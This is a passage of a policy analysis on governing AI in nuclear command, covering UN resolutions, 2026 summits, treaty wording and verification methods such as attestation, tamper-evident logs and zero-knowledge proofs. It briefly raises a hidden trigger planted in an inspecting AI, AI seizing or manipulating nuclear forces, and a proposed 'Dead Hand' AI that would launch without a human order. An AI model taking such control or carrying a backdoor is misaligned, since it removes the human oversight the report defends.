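Mexico proposed the resolution, and a committee of the UN General Assembly approved it on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, France, Israel and North Korea were among the states that voted against it in committee. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

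*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes a US objection only to a companion resolution on military AI in general. The US delegation warned that this resolution could lead to a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology, although the United States had voted for a similar text in 2024. Klare considers the US vote against the nuclear resolution consistent with that view.

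France's objection must have been somewhat different, because it opposed the nuclear resolution but not the companion. Two parts of the nuclear text would be awkward for a state that relies on deterrence. The preamble calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and the demand for oversight covers the whole command system, whereas France's pledge covers only critical actions. Either could explain the French vote, but this is an inference from the texts.

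The companion resolution led to a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first such gathering under UN auspices. The Assembly also put AI in nuclear command on the agenda of its session that autumn. It is unclear whether that session produced a successor to resolution 80/23.

Support for the idea remains strongest among states that have no nuclear weapons. At the first review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons, 75 states called for nuclear arms to stay under full human control and warned of the dangers of AI in command systems. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026). India's position is at least close to the principle. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, finds that the resolution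 and India's 2026 statement to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, both express the conviction that human judgment must remain central.

### Treaties and summits in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. It limited warheads, missiles and bombers but not the software that commands them, so its expiry removed no restriction on AI. But it left the two countries without a binding nuclear arms treaty to which they could have added such a restriction. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that President Trump wants a replacement that includes China.

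The NPT review conference also ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026), so any language on AI in its drafts is not an agreed commitment.

In September the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, it is meant to let the two governments notify each other of AI-related threats. Notification could help if, for example, an AI agent broke into a military network and the other side suspected a deliberate attack. But it would not limit how either country uses AI, and the dialogue has produced no publicly known rule for nuclear forces.

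A week before Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the *South China Morning Post* reported that their officials were discussing an agreement to control AI in the nuclear field. Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) adds that the negotiators had dropped North Korea's nuclear weapons and Ukraine as possible topics. Zerkalo.az's *Китай, Россия и США обсуждают контроль над применением ИИ в ядерных арсеналах* cites a source saying the talks focused on areas where the three could agree, such as AI in nuclear command. Both outlets relied on the Hong Kong newspaper's unnamed sources, so these accounts amount to a single piece of evidence.

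The declaration that followed does not mention AI. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) has four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear war. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and say their countries will hold a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. The newspaper's source had said officials were also discussing a joint statement against nuclear war, so the report was at least partly right. The leaders may have failed to agree on AI, or the source may have exaggerated how far the talks had got.

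The declaration commits the three powers to very little. It sets no date for the dialogue, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports Putin's remark that nobody would be forced to comply. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed the declaration's sentence on nuclear war in 1985. The five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT repeated it in January 2022, a few weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

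Trump and Xi may have gone further in their separate meeting. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports what US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on television the next day. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. The first version would cover much targeting and perhaps the assessment of warnings. The last would allow AI to do all of that work if someone approved the start of the operation. No agreed text is publicly known, so nobody outside the two governments can tell which version Xi accepted, if any.

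### Who has promised what

| Text | Who is committed | Legal force | Functions covered | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French pledge, 2022 | The three governments | None | The decision, and "critical" actions that inform it or carry it out | Nobody outside each government |
| Summit blueprint, September 2024 | About 60 states, without China or Russia | None | Much the same | Nobody |
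| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | United States and China | None | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Nobody |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | US government | Enacted policy without penalties | Weapons, validation of orders, human action in carrying them out | Congress |
| Block Nuclear Launch bill, 2023 | Nobody: it lapsed | Would have been a spending ban | Launch, and choosing or engaging targets | Congress and federal auditors, had it passed |
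| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Addressed to all nuclear-armed states | Recommendation | The whole command system | Nobody; states may report voluntarily |
| Trump-Xi understanding, November 2026 | United States and China, by the American account | None known | Major military actions | Nobody |
| Three-power declaration, November 2026 | China, Russia and United States | None | AI not mentioned | Nobody |

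Only the 2022 pledge, the blueprint that repeats it and resolution 80/23 clearly cover the information used to make a decision. No nuclear-weapon state voted for the resolution, and the pledge and the blueprint leave each government to define the key word, "critical".

### "Human in the loop" as a legal phrase

International law has no agreed definition of a human in the loop. A person who watches and can intervene, but need not act before each step, is often described as "on the loop", and "oversight" in resolution 80/23 could mean only that. The phrase "positive human actions" in section 1638 comes closer to requiring a person to act, but Congress applied it only to carrying out the president's decisions.

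Suppose one AI model merges satellite and radar data and outputs a 97% chance of attack. A warning officer approves this estimate without seeing the separate readings. A language model then drafts three responses, the president picks one within six minutes, and two people at each weapon confirm the order.

This arrangement satisfies the Biden-Xi statement, because a person made the decision. It also appears to satisfy section 1638 and would have been legal under the 2023 bill. A critic could argue that it violates the 2022 pledge, because the merged report was critical to informing the decision and the officer had no real control over it. The government could reply that the officer was involved, since the report went no further until he approved it. They could have the same argument over the word "oversight" in Resolution 80/23.

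None of these texts therefore clearly forbids a launch decision based entirely on AI output. A rule that did would have to specify what the person exercising control must be able to see and how long they must have to examine it. For example, it could require that warning officers always receive the separate satellite and radar readings. Research on warning crews could supply the numbers for such a rule, which would help define "human control" precisely enough for lawyers to apply.

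### Why governments prefer narrow wording

Most governments give up nothing by promising that people will decide on nuclear use, because their leaders want to keep that power anyway. A state that relies on automatic retaliation would give up more. Neither Russia, which inherited the Perimeter retaliation system, nor North Korea, which has a law on automatic strikes, has joined any of the pledges on human control in the table.

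A wider promise would restrict programmes that governments want, such as the Pentagon's planned software for combining missile-warning data. A ban on AI in warning systems would also require states to say which of their software counts as AI. In doing so, a state might have to reveal how its sensors work, and it would have little means of checking what its rival said.

The United States and China also worry about different things. *Американският изкуствен интелект може да унищожи китайските ядрени ракети*, a Bulgarian summary of reporting by The New York Times, describes a review of more than 100 studies by Chinese researchers, some of whom fear that American AI could find and destroy China's nuclear missiles before China could fire them. Neither a rule about who makes the launch decision nor any other text in the table addresses that danger. China has about 620 warheads, while the United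 States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, and it has so far refused wider limits on its forces. The launch decision is one of the few subjects on which China and the United States can agree without taking up that dispute, but no official talks followed the 2024 statement.

Starting with a narrow promise is defensible because it rules out the most extreme use of AI and gives diplomats wording to build on that both sides have already accepted. The 2022 pledge shows that governments can accept broader wording, at least among allies.

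### Limits set by AI companies

AI companies restrict some military uses in their contracts and usage policies. These terms bind only the customer, and a company can change or waive them. Published policies commonly forbid help with making nuclear weapons, which is different from advising the people who command existing ones.

A dispute in early 2026 showed how far such limits depend on the customer's consent. Anthropic, which makes Claude, refused a Pentagon demand to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the dispute went to court. OpenAI reached its own agreement, and its published terms bar the military from using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. If the Pentagon relaxed that policy, the contract would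 prohibit less.

Neither company's restriction on autonomous weapons would stop a planner from asking a model for nuclear options, because a person would still choose among them. Companies also have trouble enforcing their terms. They can monitor use on their own servers but see much less once a model runs on an isolated classified network. A government that finds one supplier's terms too strict can switch to another, or download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's knowledge.

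## Research that would make limits on nuclear AI verifiable

None of the existing pledges on nuclear AI provides for verification, a way for one state to check that another is keeping an agreement. Software is harder to verify than missiles. Satellites can photograph silos and submarines in port, and developing a new missile takes factories, test flights and years of work. Software leaves no such traces, and an engineer can copy a program in seconds or replace the approved version as soon as inspectors leave.

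Letting inspectors read the code would help with verification but create a worse problem, because an adversary that knew exactly how a state transmits launch orders might be able to block a genuine order or forge one. Researchers therefore need measurements that confirm compliance and reveal almost nothing else.

### The neutron detector of the INF Treaty

American and Soviet negotiators solved a similar problem in the late 1980s. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. This included the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which flew further. Fujimoto and Benz describe the two missiles as externally identical, but the Federation of American Scientists' history of the inspections, *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, describes a more specific American worry that a sealed SS-25 canister might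 conceal an SS-20. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so the neutrons coming through the canister wall formed different patterns.

The two governments set out the measurements in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, signed in December 1989. To establish benchmark readings for each type of missile, American inspectors chose two canisters of each type from nine that the Soviet side presented. The procedure called for readings at 73 set points around the front of each canister and up to 24 more. On later visits, inspectors compared a canister with the SS-25 benchmark. The missile passed if the readings differed by no more than 50%; otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister. Inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened regardless of the readings, which would have made it risky to shield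 the extra warheads.

The Soviet side also needed to know that the detector was not a spying device. The Americans had to bring three detectors, and the Soviet Union could buy any one of them and examine it for 30 days before deciding whether to allow the others, which it could also partly dismantle. Between inspections, the detectors stayed in sealed containers in a store that neither side could open alone. Sandia Lab News reports that Sandia designed the equipment and that inspectors later used it under START and New START to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear really were.

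The method's map of neutron readings did give some idea of where the warheads were, and the Soviet Union accepted this. Parties to an AI agreement would likewise have to decide how much information they would let verification reveal.

Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent of the neutron detector. Researchers can't yet look inside a large model and show, to the satisfaction of all experts, that it will not recommend escalation. Rules about what a model may be connected to are more promising than rules about how it behaves.

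### A rule that inspectors might be able to check

Suppose two states agree that software may not send a launch order without human action. Each could route every launch order through small devices that transmit only after two people turn keys at separate consoles. Warning models and planning tools could then stay secret, provided that nothing can bypass the devices.

An inspector would need a declared architecture, a diagram of every route from the command posts to the weapons with the gates marked. The inspector would also need evidence that each gate runs the declared software, and a record of the gate's use that nobody can alter unnoticed. The host state would need a way to hide everything else. Computer scientists have a partial answer to each need.

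### Software attestation

Attestation is a method for showing a distant person which program a computer has loaded. It relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows how to write a different program with the same one. For a launch gate, attestation would work as follows:

1. Both sides examine the gate's short program, approve it and record its fingerprint.
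2. Whenever the gate starts, a security chip inside it calculates the fingerprint of the program before the program runs.
3. The inspector sends the chip a random number, so that the host can't replay an old answer.
4. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key that never leaves the chip.
5. The inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved one.

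Many business laptops already contain such a chip, and cloud companies offer attestation for servers that run AI models. But commercial attestation mostly protects customers against remote attackers and dishonest staff, whereas a nuclear state would own the gate and could take it apart in a laboratory. In October 2025 university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from current server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. With such a key, a host could sign the approved fingerprint while running any program it liked.

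*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors may need new chips, or existing ones fitted with a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure. The two sides would also have to agree on who makes the chip, since neither would trust the other's factory. One option, modelled on the INF procedure, is for the inspectors to bring several chips and the host to pick some to dissect. Even a chip that has not been tampered with reports only what the gate loaded. It would not detect a flaw that both sides had missed when they approved the program, or an attack that changed the program's behaviour after it started.

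### Tamper-evident logs

The gate could also keep a log in which every entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone later changes entry 10, its fingerprint changes, so entry 11 and every entry after it no longer match. The inspector needs to hold only the latest fingerprint, perhaps sent once a day, which reveals nothing about the entries. After an incident, the host can disclose a few entries, and the inspector can check them against the fingerprints received earlier.

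Log entries are short and predictable, so an inspector could discover what an entry contains by guessing its text and testing the guess against its fingerprint. Adding a long random number to each entry prevents this. The gate should also write an entry every minute, whether or not anything has happened, because a burst of entries would reveal an exercise or an alert.

Logs of this kind are the most mature of the three techniques. Web browsers have used public ones for years to expose forged security certificates. But the host can still rewrite anything it has recorded since it last sent a fingerprint, and the log omits any event that the gate never recorded. An entry can show that two keys turned, but not that people rather than a motor turned them, or that those people had time to think.

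### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing why. In the standard teaching example, a host claims to have coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, but wants to keep the colouring secret. The host swaps the colours around at random and covers every country. The inspector points to one border, and the host uncovers the two countries on either side, which should have different colours. They then repeat the process, with the host swapping the colours again each time.

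The inspector never learns the colouring, because each round shows only two different colours, and the colours change every round. But a cheat will eventually be caught. If the map has 1,000 borders and the colouring is wrong at one of them, each round has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the error. The chance of cheating undetected for 10,000 rounds is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

Mathematicians have shown how to turn any claim that a computer could quickly check, given the secret, into a puzzle of this kind. Modern versions replace the rounds with a single file. For the launch rule, the host would give the inspector a fingerprint of its secret wiring diagram. Both sides would agree on a program that checks whether every route in a diagram goes through a gate. The host would run that program privately and send a proof that the diagram with this fingerprint had passed. The inspector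 would learn that every declared route goes through a gate, but not where the routes run.

Some cryptocurrencies already use zero-knowledge proofs to confirm transactions, but proofs about AI are less developed. Wehsener and colleagues, who recommend zero-knowledge reviews of AI software, cite a 2021 method for proving that an image classifier produced a stated result. Producing a proof can take thousands of times more computing than running the program, which is tolerable for a wiring diagram but a serious obstacle for a large language model.

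The proof concerns a diagram, so the larger difficulty is confirming that the diagram matches the cables. Inspectors could pick a few junctions at random and ask to see only those. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also raises the possibility of letting an AI system read the sensitive material and report only its conclusion. Both sides would have to be sure that nobody had planted a hidden trigger in that system, and no one can yet give that assurance.

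### The undeclared second system

A state could pass all these checks and still have another, undeclared transmitter in a bunker. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, checks that a state's declarations are both correct and complete. Attestation, logs and zero-knowledge proofs help only with checking correctness.

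One way to approach completeness is to start from the weapons, because states can count those. A launch order has to reach a missile, however many secret transmitters exist, so if the agreed gate sat at each launcher, inspectors would not need to find every command post. Suppose a state has 400 launchers and has secretly fitted 20 with a receiver that bypasses the gate. Inspecting one launcher at random would have a 5% chance of finding a violation. Inspectors would have to examine 55 launchers for a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. The INF Treaty initially allowed 20 short-notice inspections a year. At that rate, with one launcher per visit, this would take almost three years.

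States would resist having foreign inspectors so close to the weapons, where sabotage would do the most harm. The method also assumes that inspectors could recognise a hidden receiver. It does not suit a weapon like Poseidon, which has no crew on board to turn the keys. For such weapons, Su and colleagues propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear systems. They add that the ban might have to cover every platform able to carry either nuclear or conventional arms, because states could otherwise relabel a nuclear drone as a conventional one.

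A mock inspection would show how well these methods work, and it would need no secret data. One team would build an imitation launch network, sometimes with a hidden bypass, and another team would inspect it under the agreed rules. Britain and Norway ran a similar exercise for warhead dismantlement in 2009, with Norway playing the nuclear state. If the inspectors found all of 60 bypasses, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that their miss rate was below 5% for bypasses of that kind. The organisers should also quiz the inspectors about parts of the design that were meant to stay hidden. If the inspectors answered better than people who had never seen the network, the inspection would have revealed protected information.

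### Limits on computing power

Computer chips are physical objects, so states can count them more easily than they can count programs. Fujimoto and Benz propose monitoring, and perhaps limiting, the computing power that states use to develop military AI. Restricting the limits to military systems would avoid much of the harm to innovation and privacy that critics expect from limits on all AI. The proposal assumes that computing power is more closely related to risk in military AI than in AI generally, a hypothesis they want researchers to test. They also want states to agree on which parts of a system, such as its code, training data and logs, to open to one another, because under present commitments on AI each party checks its own compliance.

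The hypothesis is worth testing, but a limit on computing power would not help enforce the launch rule. Soviet engineers built Perimeter with the computers of the 1980s, and a program that launches missiles when a few conditions are met would run on a cheap modern chip. A narrow missile-warning model would probably fall below any realistic limit too. The limit would mainly affect large planning and advisory models, and a military could evade it by copying a model that a company had trained for civilian customers. A test of the hypothesis should therefore include small models and models adapted from commercial ones.

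Wehsener and colleagues also think computing power is probably the easiest AI-related technology to verify. Participants in their study suggested licensing private computing firms and checking where processors go. But the study casts doubt on the popular idea of an "IAEA for compute", because some states are outside the nuclear inspection system and others accept inspections only on terms they offer voluntarily. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* encourages states to build AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors can monitor the data centres without seeing those sites. This advice is of little use for AI that belongs to the nuclear forces.

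### A treaty without verification

The Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but has no formal verification system. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme, which Russia's president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Talks on an inspection protocol collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

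Fujimoto and Benz give three reasons why states never agreed on inspections. The work involves private companies as well as governments, many countries can now do it, and most of it has peaceful uses. They expect military AI to be harder still, because software is intangible, changes quickly and comes from complicated supply chains.

The comparison is persuasive for language models that summarise intelligence, since a nuclear planner and an insurance company could use the same model. It is weaker for launch control equipment, because few organisations operate it, it has no civilian purpose, and it may stay in service for decades. Negotiators who want a verifiable rule would do better to start with launch control than with a general limit on AI in nuclear forces.

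### Measures that need less access

A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a declaration, notification or hotline, that reduces mistrust without limiting weapons. With US State Department sponsorship, Wehsener and colleagues developed a list of such measures, partly through a tabletop exercise. Players acted as national security advisers in a crisis among four fictional countries. AI took on more tasks in the nuclear system with each round, first combining data, then supporting decisions and finally choosing targets.

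The players trusted human advice more than machine advice. Some were willing to leave the AI on during the crisis to see how well it did, but not to rely on it. The players soon worried about the other side's AI, especially that a rival in a hurry might skip testing. Some proposed telling the adversary that their own systems were still at the research stage, which the adversary would have had no way to check.

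The study sorts the measures into four groups and grades each by effort. The table gives the study's examples from both ends of each scale.

| Kind of measure | Small step | Large step |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI in weapons | A general says publicly that his country would not build a Dead Hand with AI | Nuclear states sign a joint agreement |
| Safety and responsible use | An official promises internal testing standards for nuclear systems | Several states agree on testing standards, with inspections |
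| Crisis communication | An ambassador sends a counterpart a WhatsApp message about an AI incident | American, Russian and Chinese leaders share a hotline |
| Education and exchange | Company researchers in two allied countries talk informally | The UN creates a working group of company representatives |

Su and colleagues suggest that each nuclear state publish its strategy for using AI in nuclear forces. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, goes further and wants military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, with independent audits. A declaration is most useful if it is specific enough for evidence to contradict it. A leaked document or a defector could contradict "no learned model contributes to the confidence level that our warning crews report", but not a vague statement such as "we use AI responsibly". Researchers could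 draft a standard form for states to declare an AI system's function, the human role and the fallback without disclosing the design.

Participants in the tabletop exercise thought that shared testing tools would give rival states a common language for discussing reliability, but that a state that learned too much about another's tests could use them to improve its own weapons. The technical experts among them believed that states could agree on standards without revealing sensitive methods. A shared collection of reconstructed false alarms would be an inexpensive way to test this.

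**Incident notification.** Su and colleagues propose rules of conduct modelled on two American-Soviet agreements, one from 1972 on naval incidents and one from 1989 on dangerous military activities. These agreements set procedures for tense encounters without limiting the forces themselves. An AI version might require a state to warn others if an autonomous vessel stopped responding near foreign submarines, or if a software fault had put its forces on alert. States would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an incident. The INF parties sent all their notifications through dedicated risk reduction centres, and a similar arrangement could handle notifications of AI incidents.

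**Crisis communication links.** Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963, and in 2013 they agreed on a link for cyber incidents. Su and colleagues suggest links for incidents involving AI, which they think could be particularly relevant for India and Pakistan. Fujimoto and Benz point out that governments usually calm a crisis by explaining what went wrong, but engineers may be unable to explain why a model failed or promise that it will not fail again. A tamper-evident log could help. A government that said a missile unit had moved because of a software error could release the relevant entries, and the other side could check them against fingerprints it had received before the crisis. Researchers could use a wargame to test whether players find such evidence more convincing than a leader's word.

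Kimball wants nuclear states to discuss automated firebreaks that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear escalation. The simplest is a one-way link, hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. A planning model behind such a link could receive intelligence reports but could not send anything to the launch network. Engineers could describe this design to a rival without revealing what the model does, and an inspector could check the hardware more easily than a program. The link would not stop a person from relaying the model's bad advice to the launch network.

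Su and colleagues cite past cooperation among nuclear states on permissive action links as a precedent for sharing safety technology. Talks on such sharing could take place at the meetings recommended in the Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), which grew out of a dialogue among experts from the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The five governments would hold periodic technical meetings, with senior leaders joining at least once every two years. Between meetings, the engineers could run joint simulation exercises. A good first exercise would use a mock launch network with a few hidden bypasses.

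## Whether technical research and legal limits need each other

Laws could forbid some uses of AI in nuclear command, and research could make other uses safer. The argument that governments need both has four steps:

1. A ban on automated launch still permits AI that shapes a leader's decision, such as missile-warning models and language models that draft options.
2. This AI can fail in ways that such a ban does not prevent.
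3. A legal limit is weak if other states cannot check it.
4. Governments therefore need research as well as law, to find and reduce the failures and to make the limits checkable.

Most existing pledges and laws on AI and nuclear launch cover only the decision or the carrying out of an order, which anyone can confirm by reading them. The evidence that AI fails is strong but indirect, because it comes from Patriot batteries, telescope recordings and fictional crises rather than from a learned model in a nuclear command centre. The claim that limits are weak without verification is a judgment from history, and its best-known support is the secret Soviet biological weapons programme.

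The conclusion also depends on two unstated assumptions. The first is that states will probably keep adding AI to warning and planning. If a ban kept AI out of both, there would be little reason to make it reliable. The second is that research can find or reduce the failures at a reasonable cost, which is plausible for narrow warning models but much less certain for language models.

Even if all of this is right, it shows only that law needs research. Research also needs law, because reliability does not settle who may order a launch. A machine that launched weapons without a human order, exactly when its programmers intended, would be perfectly reliable, and some governments might want one.

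### Who makes the argument

*Modernizing Arms Control* (Guerra, 2024) comes closest to the full argument that technical research and legal limits need each other. Guerra calls a legal requirement for human oversight "essential but insufficient", because people could end up routinely approving whatever the machine produces. She wants Congress to ban fully autonomous nuclear weapons, fund research on AI safety and interpretability, and support confidence-building with China. She would also separate early warning from the rest of the command system, so that a person has to translate one system's output before another can use it.

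Guerra acknowledges that tools for explaining a model's output need time and computing power, which could cancel out the speed that made the AI attractive. She also concedes that a human-control rule would be more useful in negotiations with Beijing if it were still policy rather than law, though she doubts such talks will happen soon.

Kimball likewise calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, and worries that commanders will choose from machine-generated options that leave out creative solutions. His remedies are mostly political. He asks for reporting, audits and less hurried war plans, along with technical talks on firebreaks, but does not propose a research programme.

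Fujimoto and Benz emphasize verification most. They conclude that two states that let advanced models help make their decisions could not realistically enforce any arms control agreement, because nobody can yet check how such models will behave. This goes too far, since a rule that people must turn the keys at a launch site does not depend on how planning models behave. The conclusion is sounder for agreements about the advice these models give.

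The best-known recent appeal came from a meeting of more than 200 Nobel laureates, scientists, religious leaders and others in July 2026. They announced it at Rome's city hall (Clarke, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, 2026). *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026) calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. It also calls for nuclear states to carry out fail-safe reviews, which look for ways that a person or an AI could take control of nuclear forces or manipulate them.

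The only research the laureates request on governing AI concerns new international institutions. But they do not define "reckless", and treaty negotiators would need a test to tell reckless integration from careful integration. Much of that test would have to come from research on how these systems fail, which the appeal does not mention.

### A moratorium until the technology is ready

Research on reliability could backfire by making states readier to use AI. Suppose a planning tool makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 uses, and staff use it 100 times a year. One such error would happen every ten years on average. If research halves the error rate and commanders respond by using the tool three times as often, one would happen about every seven years.

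Nobody has measured whether governments behave this way. The West Point experiment hints that they might, since cadets changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, even though its advice was no better. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility that AI's known risks could make decision-makers more cautious about where they use it. If so, research that reduced those risks might also reduce the caution. The same article describes the evidence on AI and stability as "nascent" at best.

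People who share this worry may prefer a moratorium. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023), a study for the European Leadership Network think tank, urges China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States to stop integrating high-risk models into their nuclear command systems. A scoring system would determine which models are high-risk. Saltini is most concerned about large language models, because they are opaque and unreliable. For less risky models, she recommends official talks on human control and expert talks on how to assure it. The network holds no formal policy positions, so the proposal is best read as hers.

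It is not clear when the moratorium would end. According to the European Leadership Network's summary of the study, the moratorium should last until states agree on a comprehensive framework for assessing risk. In a separate commentary for the network, Saltini calls for a moratorium on neural networks in critical systems until the technology is "fully explainable" and its limitations are solved. Diplomats might agree on a framework within a few years, but neural networks may never become fully explainable. In that case, the moratorium would become a permanent ban covering missile-warning classifiers as well as language models.

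Both versions need research, because someone has to score the models and someone has to judge whether the limitations are solved. Saltini also warns that fear of falling behind could push states to adopt systems whose reliability nobody has verified. If states would adopt these systems anyway, stopping the research would only leave them knowing less about the systems' faults.

A government could reasonably keep language models out of nuclear planning for now and also fund research into how they fail. It would lose little by excluding them while the older procedures still work. The objection that research encourages adoption is much stronger against research meant to make the tools faster or more accurate, since its main effect is to make them more attractive to buy.

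### Leaders who would never hand over the decision

Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, thinks funders have spent millions of dollars on an unrealistic danger. Singer argues that politicians are too confident in themselves to let a machine choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone start a nuclear war, and that authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power. In Singer's view, Biden and Xi agreed so easily in 2024 to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons because neither had ever considered doing otherwise.

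Singer's AI Frontiers article also describes a study of more than 9,000 requests for AI projects published by China's military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is useful evidence about what the Chinese military buys openly, but weaker evidence about nuclear command, because any military would be unlikely to advertise such projects. Singer adds that armed forces use AI mostly in support roles such as logistics and medicine. In combat, they want it for fast conventional fighting, where targets move, whereas nuclear targets are large and usually chosen in advance.

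He is probably right that few leaders would give up the final decision, although the Soviet Union's Perimeter shows that a frightened government may partly give it up. But the case for research holds even if no leader does, since AI can also influence the briefings leaders rely on. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* similarly argues that AI's most important effect on nuclear strategy will be on how people think about escalation and risk.

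Singer himself lists hallucinations, biased algorithms and overconfident users among the ways AI could lead people into war. His objection is therefore a reason to research summaries, warning displays and the people who use them, and not to spend more on scenarios in which a model controls nuclear launch.

### The case for an automated response

A few specialists want more automation in nuclear command. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) start from how little time a president might have to decide. Stealthy cruise missiles are hard to detect, hypersonic gliders can manoeuvre around defences, and a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. An enemy that expected to destroy the American command system before anyone could respond might be tempted to strike first.

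They consider three ways out that do not involve AI:

- The United States could build forces able to survive a surprise attack, for example by putting land-based missiles on trucks and trains. It would then have to accept a first strike's casualties and the possible loss of its leaders.
- It could improve its intelligence and strike first when an attack seemed imminent, which they call contrary to American values.
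- It could place missiles close to its rivals, so that they faced the same short warning and agreed to negotiate. One rival's refusal could turn this into an arms race.

Their fourth option is an AI system that carries out the response the president has chosen in advance for each kind of attack. The AI would detect the attack, choose the matching response and direct the forces. Unlike Perimeter, it would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons, without waiting for nuclear explosions.

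Lowther and McGiffin caution that AI is "no panacea" and that it cannot learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, as it learned the board game Go. They say their main concern is the shrinking decision time, whichever option the country chooses. Within a month, Luke O'Brien responded in *Whither Skynet?* (2019), arguing against an American Dead Hand. About five years later, Lowther and McGiffin renewed their proposal in War on the Rocks with *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, citing China's nuclear build-up, Russia's threats over Ukraine and North Korea's growing arsenal.

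The best reply is that the proposal removes people at the point where they contribute most to safety. In the earlier invented example of missile warning, satellite and radar software shared 1% of their errors and produced a confirmed false alarm once every 190 years on average. People acted on one in 100 of these alarms, so an accidental launch would happen once every 19,000 years. If a machine acted on every confirmed alarm, an accidental launch would happen once every 190 years, which is a probability of about 15% over a 30-year service life.

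The automated system would be safe only if errors in the satellite software and the radar software were almost fully independent, and showing that would take centuries of testing. A machine that waited for nuclear explosions would be much less prone to false alarms, but it would lack the speed that Lowther and McGiffin want.

Their worry about a strike on the leadership is harder to dismiss. Missile submarines would probably survive one, but their crews would still need an order. A clear line of succession and tougher radio links would address this without giving a machine the power to launch.

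### Whether states gain by automating

A government could also use automation for blackmail. Starting a nuclear war against a nuclear-armed rival is close to suicidal, so a threat to do so is hard to believe. Handing the launch decision to a machine could make the threat more believable, because the leader would find it harder to back out. A driver in a game of chicken does the same by throwing away the steering wheel. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this idea on British citizens and members of Parliament.

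All participants read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, and Vladimir Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version the threat was ordinary, and in the other Russian AI would launch automatically when early-warning systems detected NATO's attack. In both, British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would carry out the threat and said whether Britain should join a NATO attack anyway.

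In the two public surveys, each person read one version, chosen at random. The first survey specified whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The second left this out, which weakened the contrast between the versions and made any effect harder to detect. Because there were few MPs, each read both versions, in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | First public survey (800 people, September 2023) | Second public survey (about 1,060 people, February 2024) | MPs (117, October 2024) |
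|---|---|---|---|
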